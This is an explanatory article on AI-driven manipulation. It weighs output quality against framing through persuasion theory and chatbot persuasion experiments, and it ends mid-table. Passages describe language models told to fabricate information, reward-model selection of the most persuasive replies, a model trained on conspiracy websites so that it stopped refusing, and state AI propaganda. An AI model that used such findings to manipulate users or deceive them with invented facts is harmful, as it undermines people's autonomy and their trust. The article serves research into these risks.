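# Output quality and framing in AI-driven manipulation

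## What counts as quality and what counts as framing

AI-driven manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by means that bypass their judgement. It mostly involves large language models, which write text and hold conversations, and generators of images, voices and video. One view is that higher-quality output, such as better arguments and more convincing fakes, does more harm. Another is that the harm depends mainly on how the material reaches people, including who seems to be speaking, what the audience feels and how often they encounter it. The question is open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds only limited evidence on what makes AI content more or less manipulative.

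Suppose a town is about to vote on a transport tax. One resident reads a chatbot-written page against the tax. The page is clear, it cites the council's accounts and its figures are right, but she reads it only once. Her neighbour sees an AI-made picture of a burnt-out bus twenty times in two weeks. The lettering on the bus is gibberish and one passenger has six fingers, but each time the picture comes from an account he follows and trusts. It isn't obvious which of them is more likely to vote no.

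There are similar cases to the neighbour's on a far larger scale. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models will help to write propaganda, describes how Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-made images and video during the 2025–2026 conflict with the United States and Israel to exaggerate Iran's military strength. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024), the journalist Mathew Ingram argued that the realism of a deepfake (an AI-made fake of a real person or event) "isn't critical to what makes it convincing". Ingram thought it mattered more who the material comes from, how it makes people feel and whether it suits what they already believe. This is a hypothesis that the article doesn't test, since it relies on interviews with people who study influence campaigns and includes no measurements of its own.

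### Two lists, and where they blur

Output quality covers four properties of what an AI system produces. Realism is how hard it is to tell a synthetic picture, voice or video from a recording. Accuracy is the extent to which the output's factual statements are true. Argument strength is how well the reasons given, if true, support the conclusion, and fluency is how smoothly the output reads or sounds. Outputs often have some of these properties without the others. For example, a model can write a fluent paragraph around an invented statistic, and a blurred phone clip can be accurate but contain no argument.

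Framing here means what surrounds the argument. It includes the apparent source (a doctor, a friend, a chatbot), the reason given for the message, the emotion the message stirs up, and how many times a person encounters it.

Emotion and the number of claims don't fit neatly into either list. Emotion is strictly part of the output, since a model can write a frightening sentence as easily as a statistic, but it belongs with framing because a writer can add fear to a message without adding a reason. The number of claims is harder to place. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation and separately scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. Later sections call this count claim density. You can't tell from the count alone whether twenty claims make a stronger case than five or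 only seem to.

Communication researchers also use "framing" more narrowly, to mean the choice of emphasis or wording. Druckman (2001) describes frames in communication as the words, images, phrases and presentation styles a speaker uses to pass on information. A standard example is a surgeon who can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate; some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the first. Michael Cacciatore, Dietram Scheufele and Shanto Iyengar complained in *The end of framing as we know it* that ambiguity about the term had become dysfunctional, and Cacciatore told the University of Georgia's news service that the concept had grown "incredibly broad" and had blended with general elements of persuasion. The broad sense is open to that complaint, but it is useful because it covers in one term the things an influence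 campaign can change without changing the argument.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

Persuasion means any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it as an umbrella term for influence that the target could in principle resist, which leaves out coercion. Under the umbrella they put rational persuasion, which supplies "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence", and manipulation. Their definition of a manipulative AI output has three parts:

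1. The output is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
2. It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It does so in a way likely to undermine the person's autonomy in thinking or the quality of their decision.

In short, manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason.

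El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Emotion alone doesn't mark the line. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulation by chatbots, correctly treats emotional framing as influence that can work apart from an argument's merits. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that graphic pictures of smoking's effects are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell the viewer nothing new. The same entry lists nagging and peer pressure among the tactics people ordinarily call manipulation, even though the target can see what is happening. Philosophers have proposed at least three accounts of what such tactics share (bypassing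 reason, trickery and pressure), but none covers every case.

Some evaluators nearly drop the distinction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) mentions unfair and opaque influence in its definition but takes any significant shift of opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". By that rule, a chatbot that uses accurate facts to talk people out of a conspiracy theory has manipulated them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment of this kind as arguably beneficial persuasion. In that experiment, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 16.5 percentage points.

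The distinction matters because it separates two sources of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm is damage to the person's autonomy during the influence, whatever the result. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm, as when someone follows good general advice about cooking a nutritious meal and serves it to a child with an unknown allergy. Manipulation can cause process harm even when the outcome is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Most people would forgive the friend but still wish there had been an honest way to do it.

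In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use separate proxies for process harm and outcome harm. The first, propensity, is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The second, efficacy, is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change. They also hold that a manipulative attempt can wrong someone even when it fails. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

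### Sound reasoning from false facts

Suppose a chatbot argues carefully for a policy. Its conclusion follows from its premises, its tone is calm, and the listener thinks through every step, but four of the twenty figures it cites are false. Has the chatbot manipulated the listener?

Under the three-part definition, giving a listener false figures probably counts as manipulation, because misrepresenting information is one of the listed means and a decision based on false figures is a worse decision. El-Sayed and colleagues go further and say that deception always bypasses a person's rational decision-making. That seems too strong here, because the listener reasoned properly from bad information. The case therefore doesn't fit the view that manipulation bypasses reason. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, assumes that manipulation relies on fast, effortless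 thinking, which is hard to reconcile with a listener who thought slowly and hard.

Accounts of manipulation as trickery fit the case better, but they disagree about the speaker's state of mind. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes a manipulator as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones while knowing that they are bad. Other accounts require only that the reasons be bad. The two views usually give the same answer about a human liar, but it is unclear what would count as knowing for a language model. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, uses the model's written reasoning as a test. The model commits "fabrication" if that reasoning shows no solid evidence or source but the reply still contains specific false data. If one model made up a false figure and another took the same figure from a mistaken document, only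 the first would count as fabricating, though both would mislead the listener equally.

Manipulation can also rely entirely on true facts. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who argues with Bob about abortion using only accurate, relevant reasons for a view she sincerely holds. She withholds some true facts about fetal development because she expects them to mislead him. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it usually wrongs Bob. One condition for rational manipulation is that Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission. If Anna were a salesperson or a campaigning politician, he would know to look elsewhere for the other side. The same true sentences can therefore be manipulative or not depending on what the listener understands about the speaker's purpose, which is a matter of framing.

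The distinction between quality and framing is not the same as the distinction between honest and manipulative persuasion. Inaccuracy is a defect of quality, and it can make persuasion manipulative. A source label is part of framing, but an honest one ("this is from your doctor") gives the reader a good reason to pay attention.

### How an experiment measures a persuasive effect

The usual method is to assign people at random to a treatment group, which meets the persuasive material, and a control group, which does not. Everyone then rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages. Say the treatment group in an invented experiment ends with a mean of 58 and the control group with 48:

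persuasive effect = 58 − 48 = 10 percentage points

Another sample would have given a slightly different number, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Its width depends heavily on the number of participants. If individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points and each group has 500 people, the interval runs from about 7 to 13. With 40 people in each group, it runs from about −1 to 21, so the experiment has not ruled out an effect of zero.

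An effect can be precisely measured and still be small. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal information about the people they were talking to, persuasion rose by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain is almost certainly real. Percentages can make small effects look large. In the same study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from it, a difference of 2.94 points.

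Effects from different studies are often not comparable, because the control groups differ. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive conversations with no persuasive conversation. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group read cards that already argued for one side, so the results show what a chatbot adds to those cards. Akbulut and colleagues also measured belief change differently. One of their measures is whether a person crosses the midpoint of the scale towards the model's side. This counts a move from 49 to 51 but not a move from 20 to 45, which is more than ten times as large.

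The size of an effect also doesn't show how the persuader produced it. In one arm of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information. The people it spoke to reported their opinions on the same scale as everyone else, so a ten-point shift produced by fabrication would look the same as one produced by evidence.

### Three claims to test

These measurements inform company policies on capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer commits to extra safeguards. If persuasion depends mostly on framing, a threshold based on how well a model argues may measure the wrong thing.

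The idea that framing outweighs quality is really three claims, and each calls for its own experiment.

The first is that realism matters little. To test this, a researcher shows one group a crude fake and another group a polished fake with the same content, from the same source and the same number of times. If the claim is right, the effects should be nearly equal. The second is that argument quality matters little. If the apparent speaker stays the same, weak reasons should persuade about as well as strong ones, and false facts about as well as true ones. The third is that cues, meaning any single features of the framing, matter a lot. To test this, the researcher keeps the argument the same and changes the name above it, the explanation of its purpose, the emotional pitch or the number of showings.

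Any of these could be true while the others are false. People might ignore how real a picture looks and still weigh arguments closely. Arguments and cues might both matter a lot, so that a strong case from a trusted doctor persuades more people than a strong case from a stranger or a weak case from the doctor. Or realism, arguments and cues might all make little difference, if people seldom change their minds about the subject.

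"Little" is the hardest word in the list to justify. If a study finds no significant difference between crude and realistic fakes, with an interval from −5 to 6 points, realism could still matter a good deal. Only a narrow interval close to zero would support the claim that it matters little. Even a large sample can't resolve another difficulty, because realism sometimes determines who the target thinks is speaking. A cloned voice has to sound like a woman's son before she will trust it as she trusts him, so an experiment that begins by telling her who is calling would miss most of the effect of realism.

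## What theories of persuasion predict

By the 1970s, psychologists had run many experiments on persuasion but agreed on little about what the results meant. For example, expert speakers were more persuasive than non-experts in some studies, equally persuasive in others, and occasionally less persuasive. Two theories from around 1980 explain much of this inconsistency by proposing that how much the arguments and their packaging each matter depends on how hard the audience is thinking.

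### The elaboration likelihood model

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1986) assume in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that people want to hold correct attitudes but can't examine every message they meet. They use "elaboration" to mean how much a person thinks about the arguments in a message, from no thought at all to checking every argument against what the person already knows.

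Elaboration, or careful thought about a message, requires both motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when the issue affects the person directly, and among people who enjoy thinking. Ability depends on what the person knows about the subject, how clear the message is and whether anything is distracting them. A voter who cares about a tax reform but can't follow the economics has to judge it by something simpler, much as a voter who doesn't care will.

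The level of elaboration then determines what persuades a reader. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a message from the Secretary of the Treasury in favour of a tax increase. One reader goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and works out his own taxes under the new system. If his thoughts about the arguments are mostly favourable, he comes to support the increase. If they are mostly unfavourable, he may end up more opposed than he was. This is the central route. Another reader supports the increase because the Secretary seems credible. This is the peripheral route, and the Secretary's credibility is a peripheral cue, a feature that can persuade without anyone weighing the arguments. The speaker's attractiveness and the sheer number of arguments can also be cues. As readers scrutinise the arguments more, cues have relatively less influence.

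Petty and Cacioppo also predict that attitudes people form by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and resist counterarguments better than attitudes formed from cues. They reason that weighing an argument means repeatedly recalling what one knows about the subject and connecting the new material to it, whereas a cue may need only one glance. The prediction compares people who saw the same message and changed their minds by the same amount. It allows for lasting change from cues, but a persuader who relies on them should need more exposures to get it. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that constant reminders, such as repeated advertisements and political posters, might keep a cue effective for long enough to win a vote.

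People can think hard about a question without weighing the evidence fairly. A couple choosing a mortgage want the best loan and don't mind which bank offers it, so they will probably weigh the offers evenly. Parents deciding whether their children are delinquents strongly prefer one answer, so they may think just as hard but mostly produce reasons for that answer.

In this model, "argument" also covers an unusually broad range of things, namely any information that the recipient thinks bears on the merits of the case. Petty and Cacioppo's example is an advertisement for an invented cigarette brand, with riders in a mountain landscape above a list of twenty reasons to buy. The list may contain real arguments for older smokers worried about tar, while the landscape is the argument for teenagers who smoke to look tough. Teenagers who don't smoke may briefly warm to the brand because there are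 twenty reasons, without considering any of them.

This definition doesn't require an argument to be true. Petty and Cacioppo remark that experimenters can choose topics for which strong arguments are available, "even if that requires fabricating information". A listener who reasons carefully from false figures has therefore taken the central route, and a chatbot may deceive people mainly through their reasoning.

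### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken (1980) proposed a similar division in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. In systematic processing, people try to understand and evaluate the arguments. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule they have learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "I generally agree with people I like". Heuristics take less effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken expected people to use them when the answer matters little to them.

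The later version of her model differs most clearly from Petty and Cacioppo's on whether the two kinds of processing compete. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes the later version as allowing a personally important issue to increase both kinds at once, because people who want the right answer also look harder for rules that might help. The paper cites an experiment in which an expert had more influence on people with a strong preference for certainty when the issue was important to them. A simple trade-off would predict the opposite, though the elaboration likelihood model does allow for some overlap between the routes.

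The later model also has a stopping rule, which Chaiken, Akiva Liberman and Alice Eagly set out in 1989. People think until they are as confident as they want to be. Higher stakes raise the confidence they want, so they think for longer. A trusted source can shorten their thinking by making them confident enough before they have looked at much of the evidence.

In the first of her two 1980 experiments, Chaiken analysed the answers of 183 students at the University of Massachusetts. Each read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave two or six arguments, either for a trimester system or for sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, and the others expected to discuss a different one.

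Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments moved opinion by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale and two arguments by about 1.3, while the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Among the other students, the likable administrator moved opinion by 2.59 points and the unlikable one by 1.18, while the number of arguments made no significant difference. The evidence that the two groups responded differently is weaker than these results suggest. An effect that is significant in only one group may still be the same size in both, and when Chaiken tested directly whether each effect differed between the groups, neither difference was significant.

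Her second experiment, with 80 students in Toronto, gave a clearer result. Students who believed that a trimester system might arrive in 1985, probably after they had left, changed their minds more after one argument from a likable speaker (4.68 points) than after five from an unlikable one (2.18). Among students who thought it might come in 1981, the unlikable speaker's five arguments had the larger effect (3.73 points, against 2.78 for the likable speaker's one). The difference between the two groups was significant this time, although the gap within the 1981 group was not.

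Chaiken also checked whether the changes lasted. About ten days after the first experiment, an experimenter posing as a campus pollster telephoned the students. The likable administrator's effect had dropped from 2.59 to 1.65 points among students who had not expected to discuss the topic, but had held steady among those who had (2.48, then 2.78). This fits the durability prediction, but ten days is a short time and the telephone survey used a coarser scale.

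### Strong arguments against an expert's name

Another problem with Chaiken's design was that it treated the number of arguments as part of the message's content, even though a person can notice that a speech contains six arguments without considering any of them. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) therefore kept the number fixed at eight and varied how good the arguments were.

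The researchers told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies and needed students to rate the broadcast quality of some recorded statements. Every student heard the same man argue that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Half believed the change might come the following year, and half believed it would come in ten years, long after they had left. Some heard strong arguments based on statistics and other evidence, such as a claim that exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. Others heard weak arguments based on opinion and anecdote, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers attributed the statement either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class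 at a local high school.

The scores below are standardised, so one unit is roughly one standard deviation, and higher scores are more favourable to the exam. A group of 18 students who heard no speech averaged −0.18.

| | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High relevance, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| High relevance, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low relevance, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
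| Low relevance, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

To find the effect of argument strength under high relevance, average each row and subtract:

(0.64 + 0.61)/2 − (−0.38 − 0.58)/2 ≈ 1.1

The same calculation for the low-relevance rows gives about 0.3. Averaging down the columns instead gives the effect of the source, which was about 0.1 under high relevance and 0.7 under low relevance. So the quality of the case mattered about ten times as much as its source when the exam might affect the students themselves, but only about half as much when it couldn't.

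Those ratios are too uncertain to rely on. Each cell had only about 18 students, and the change in the source's effect only just reached the usual 5% threshold for significance. Weak arguments may also have contributed to the results by putting students off. Only two of the eight groups ended up significantly more favourable than the students who had heard nothing, and both had heard strong arguments on a policy for the following year.

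The experiment varied argument quality and source framing separately, but both affected how students rated the speaker's expertise, which further complicates the results. On an 11-point scale, students rated the expert source's qualifications 6.8 and the non-expert's 5.7. Students who heard strong arguments rated the speaker 7.6, and those who heard weak ones rated him 4.9. Argument quality therefore affected the speaker's apparent expertise more than the Princeton affiliation did.

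### Nine arguments or three

In 1984 Petty and Cacioppo returned to the number of arguments and varied it independently of their strength. The topic was again a compulsory exam. *Top 10 reasons*, a later paper on the number and quality of arguments, gives examples of the arguments used. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exam. One weak argument was that requiring the exam for graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

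Researchers writing for the Rotman School of Management describe this pattern of results:

| Personal relevance | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Nine persuade more than three | Nine persuade more than three |
| High | Nine persuade more than three | Nine persuade less than three |

The bottom right cell is the important one. Suppose a careful reader has one favourable thought for each strong argument and one unfavourable thought for each weak one. Nine arguments then leave a balance of +9 if they are strong and −9 if they are weak, while three leave +3 or −3. A reader who notices only the length prefers nine arguments to three in both cases. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests that if strong messages have usually been longer in a person's experience, the person may learn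 that length implies strength.

The weak arguments in this experiment were terrible, which limits how far the result generalizes. *Top 10 reasons* notes that this line of research compared strong arguments with specious ones and left out the mildly strong arguments that people regularly encounter. A modern chatbot seldom argues as badly as the racial discrimination example, so the condition that backfired may be rare in practice. The pattern also doesn't always appear. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports another experiment that used nine or three arguments, all of moderate quality, and raised involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. Neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant overall effect on any measure.

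The Rotman researchers offer one reason why extra arguments might not add to persuasion. A person who gives many arguments may seem both more expert and more biased, and the effects of these two impressions could cancel out.

### One variable in several roles

The number of arguments worked as a cue for some students and gave others more to think about. Petty and Cacioppo state the general principle that a variable can affect persuasion by serving as an argument, by serving as a cue, or by changing how much people think or in which direction.

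Expertise can play any of these roles. In the 1981 experiment, it was a cue for students with nothing at stake. If someone is unsure whether a message is worth reading, a professor's name may persuade them to read it carefully, and then the name helps only if the arguments are good. Expertise can also be an argument, as when a surgeon asks to operate on you and her training bears directly on whether you should agree.

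Some evidence suggests that sources can prompt people to think. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1983 experiment by Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher in which a socially attractive source increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. If attractiveness had been only a cue, it should have increased agreement in both cases. An experiment on AI labels can use the same test. A label that lowers agreement with strong and weak arguments alike is probably acting as a cue, while one that widens the gap in agreement between them is probably making people read more closely.

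Neither theory predicts that cues generally persuade people more than arguments do. Someone who cites the peripheral route to show that a chatbot's reasoning hardly matters overlooks the central route, in which people weigh the arguments and their quality affects persuasion.

### Objections

Critics have long complained about how "strong" is defined. Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if their thoughts are mostly unfavourable. That makes it nearly true by definition that strong arguments persuade people who think about them. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) takes up the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's point that if strong and weak messages did equally well with careful readers, researchers would blame their choice of arguments, not the theory.

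The definition is circular, but this affects only part of the prediction. Pretesting the arguments doesn't guarantee that the gap between strong and weak ones will shrink when the issue is ten years away, or that it will then start to matter whether the source is a Princeton professor. Petty and colleagues could have failed to find either effect. The circularity is a bigger problem for forecasting, because the definition gives no way to tell how strong an argument is by examining it. An evaluator would need to do that to predict whether a model that reasons better will be more persuasive.

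*The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the usual materials for testing argument quality mix strength with valence. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied the two separately, defining valence as how desirable a policy's effects would be and strength as how probable those effects are. They found that texts with strong valence arguments were more persuasive. This matters for AI because a model could become more persuasive by promising people more attractive results without getting better at showing that the results will happen.

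Kruglanski and Thompson disagree more deeply, because they think there is only one route. In their "unimodel", an expert's endorsement and a statistic are both evidence from which a person can draw a conclusion. On this account, the classic experiments confounded the type of evidence with how hard it was to process. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005), in *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion*, explore the idea that cues and arguments in earlier studies differed in difficulty and in the order people met them. The 1981 experiment fits this description, since it described the source in a sentence or so but presented the arguments in a whole recorded speech.

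The unimodel also offers a different explanation for why cues have less influence when people think hard. According to *Relevance Override*, which reports three studies, information that seems more relevant overrides information that seems less relevant if people are motivated enough to process both. Cues may have had less influence than arguments in the classic experiments because students considered them less relevant. If so, a long, relevant account of a speaker's credentials should be able to outweigh a brief, marginally relevant argument, even among the most careful listeners.

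The elaboration likelihood model already lets expertise serve as an argument, so a defender of two routes can reply that this result wouldn't refute it. But the model becomes hard to test if expertise can raise persuasion, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on its role, because almost any result will fit after the fact. The model is testable only when researchers measure or manipulate elaboration beforehand and commit to a pattern, as Petty and colleagues did in 1981. It is much less testable when someone infers from the outcome how much people thought, for example by concluding that they must have been concentrating because the label had no effect. That inference is a constant temptation outside the laboratory, where nobody has measured how closely people are reading.

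The central prediction, that higher personal stakes make people more sensitive to argument strength, seems to hold only under some conditions. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, describes earlier results on personal stakes and unbiased processing as somewhat unstable. Its two experiments gave some support to the prediction, but only for people who knew little about the topic. People who know a lot may already hold a position they want to defend. In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a dissertation that pooled earlier studies, Stiff preferred an account in which mental capacity expands to meet demand, so a motivated person could process both the arguments and the cues.

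### A feed reader and a chat user

A man scrolling through social media on a crowded train has little motivation to study an AI-written post against his town's transport tax, and the noise and the next post leave him little ability to do so. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that a better-argued version would persuade him little more. Who appears to have posted it and how many reasons it seems to list should matter more. Any change of mind should fade unless he keeps seeing similar posts, and repetition may itself make the claims seem truer (the illusory truth effect). If the tax would double his own fare and he stops to read, the quality of the argument should matter more than these cues, and any change of mind should last longer without repetition.

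A woman who spends ten minutes asking a chatbot about the same tax has chosen the subject, can ask for an explanation when she gets lost, and can raise her own objections. She should therefore be well towards the central route. Strong arguments should move her much more than weak ones, and many weak ones should put her off. The chatbot's name should matter less to her than the poster's name did to the man on the train, and any change in her view should last longer. A model that argues better should therefore persuade her more. False claims should work about as well as true ones as long as she can't tell them apart, because the effect depends on how strong the arguments seem to her.

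Her ability to evaluate the claims is uncertain, because a chatbot can produce twenty figures about municipal finance faster than she can check one. That puts her in the position of the voter who cares but can't follow the economics, and the theory predicts that she will rely on cues, including the number of figures. A link between claim density and persuasion in AI conversations therefore wouldn't show which route people had taken, because nine strong arguments persuade more than three on either route. If adding weak claims still increases persuasion, and the change fades within a month, people were probably responding to the number of claims rather than their content.

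In the heuristic-systematic model, she can weigh some of the figures and also trust the chatbot because it sounds knowledgeable. That trust may satisfy her before she reaches the awkward question. Telling her that the chatbot's operator wants to change her mind could keep her thinking. Petty and Cacioppo list forewarning of persuasive intent among the factors that can change how hard people think and in which direction, and later work on "persuasion knowledge" studies how people react once they recognise an attempt to influence them.

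Participants in chatbot experiments resemble the woman more than the man on the train, because a researcher has asked them to hold a conversation. If the theories are right, those experiments will tend to overstate how much argument quality matters in a feed and understate how much the apparent source does.

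## Experiments that vary the arguments, the facts and the model

If people think carefully about what a chatbot tells them, a model that argues better should change their minds more. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 language models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement, explained the rating in their own words, exchanged text messages with a model and then rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

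### Bigger models and better-trained ones

The researchers measured a model's scale by its training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in its initial training on text. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). That figure also reflects differences in how each company trains its models further before releasing them. When the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same further training, the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among the commercial models it was 0.32 (95% interval −1.18 to 1.85), so compute poorly predicted which of them would persuade best.

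The further training, called post-training, could matter more than size. Conversations with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5, which probably used about five times as much compute, and 8.62 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one. That is slightly more than the 3.19 points the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute over the largest models of the time. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so attributing the difference to post-training relies on the two versions of GPT-4o being about the same size. The results also don't show what OpenAI changed.

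Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade, using two methods. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made them more accurate but not reliably more persuasive (a gain of 0.26 points). The second method used a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's view. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive. One of them, small enough to run on a laptop, became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.

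Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive questions, such as whether to keep the penny. Texts from a model trained on examples of persuasive argument changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the same model before that stage. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer winning arguments to losing ones, added almost nothing. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. For example, Dalmiere and colleagues used texts instead of conversations, and they had first trained their model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing. Neither study is enough to conclude that one training method is the dangerous one.

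Personal information about the listener mattered less than scale or training. The three methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than a point. One of them gave the reward model each person's age, party, ideology and stated reasons.

### Conversation or a written message

A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive than a 200-word message from it, so the message alone must have moved opinion by about 7 points. The gap for GPT-4o was slightly smaller.

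Other researchers have found smaller effects. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared generic messages with messages tailored to the reader and with exchanges designed to make people think harder about the issue. Neither alternative was clearly more persuasive than the generic message. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text. I still expect the advantage of conversation to hold up, because Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample than either study, and Argyle and colleagues' result doesn't rule out an advantage of a few points.

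Its cause is less obvious. A chatbot can answer objections, which is what usually worries people about interactive persuasion, but over seven turns it can also present far more material than fits in 200 words.

### Counting the claims

One of the eight strategy prompts told the model to present lots of high-quality facts and evidence. Others asked for storytelling, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values) or deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing). A plain prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

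The plain prompt moved opinion by 8.34 points and the information prompt by 10.60. No other strategy beat the plain prompt by more than 1.37 points, so storytelling trailed information by at least 0.9. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than no strategy. Deep canvassing has a good record with human canvassers, so it may have failed here because a chatbot was doing it, or because the conversations were typed and lasted nine minutes.

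Hause Lin and colleagues tested the effect of removing facts in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in 2025. In their US trials, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where party loyalty mattered less, a chatbot raised support among sceptics by nearly fifteen points. PsyPost reports that the chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. Nature Asia adds that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so facts can work on people who have been warned.

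Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the amount of information affected persuasion by using GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more, and each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions in the three experiments, and for 75% among commercial models.

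These figures are easy to over-read. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence probably changes the tone, the structure and the choice of arguments too. The correlation between strategies' claim density and their persuasiveness was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. The reward model is also an awkward case. It raised the open models' output by only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have been worth

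1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

but the actual gain was 2.32. Most of what the reward model had learned to select must have been something other than extra claims, unless claims were worth far more in those models than in the rest.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt on 60 of the same positions and counted 2.01 claims per message, about 2.9 times the 2025 figure. The newer model is the most likely explanation for the increase, though the study didn't compare models directly.

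### Chatbots against debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) tested volume more directly. The researchers matched participants in real time with either a human persuader or one of several commercial models, all using the information prompt. Participants weren't told which they had. Three of the four experiments concerned attitudes to ten UK policies.

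The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Of these debaters, 43 returned for a second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

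| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best survey workers, from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
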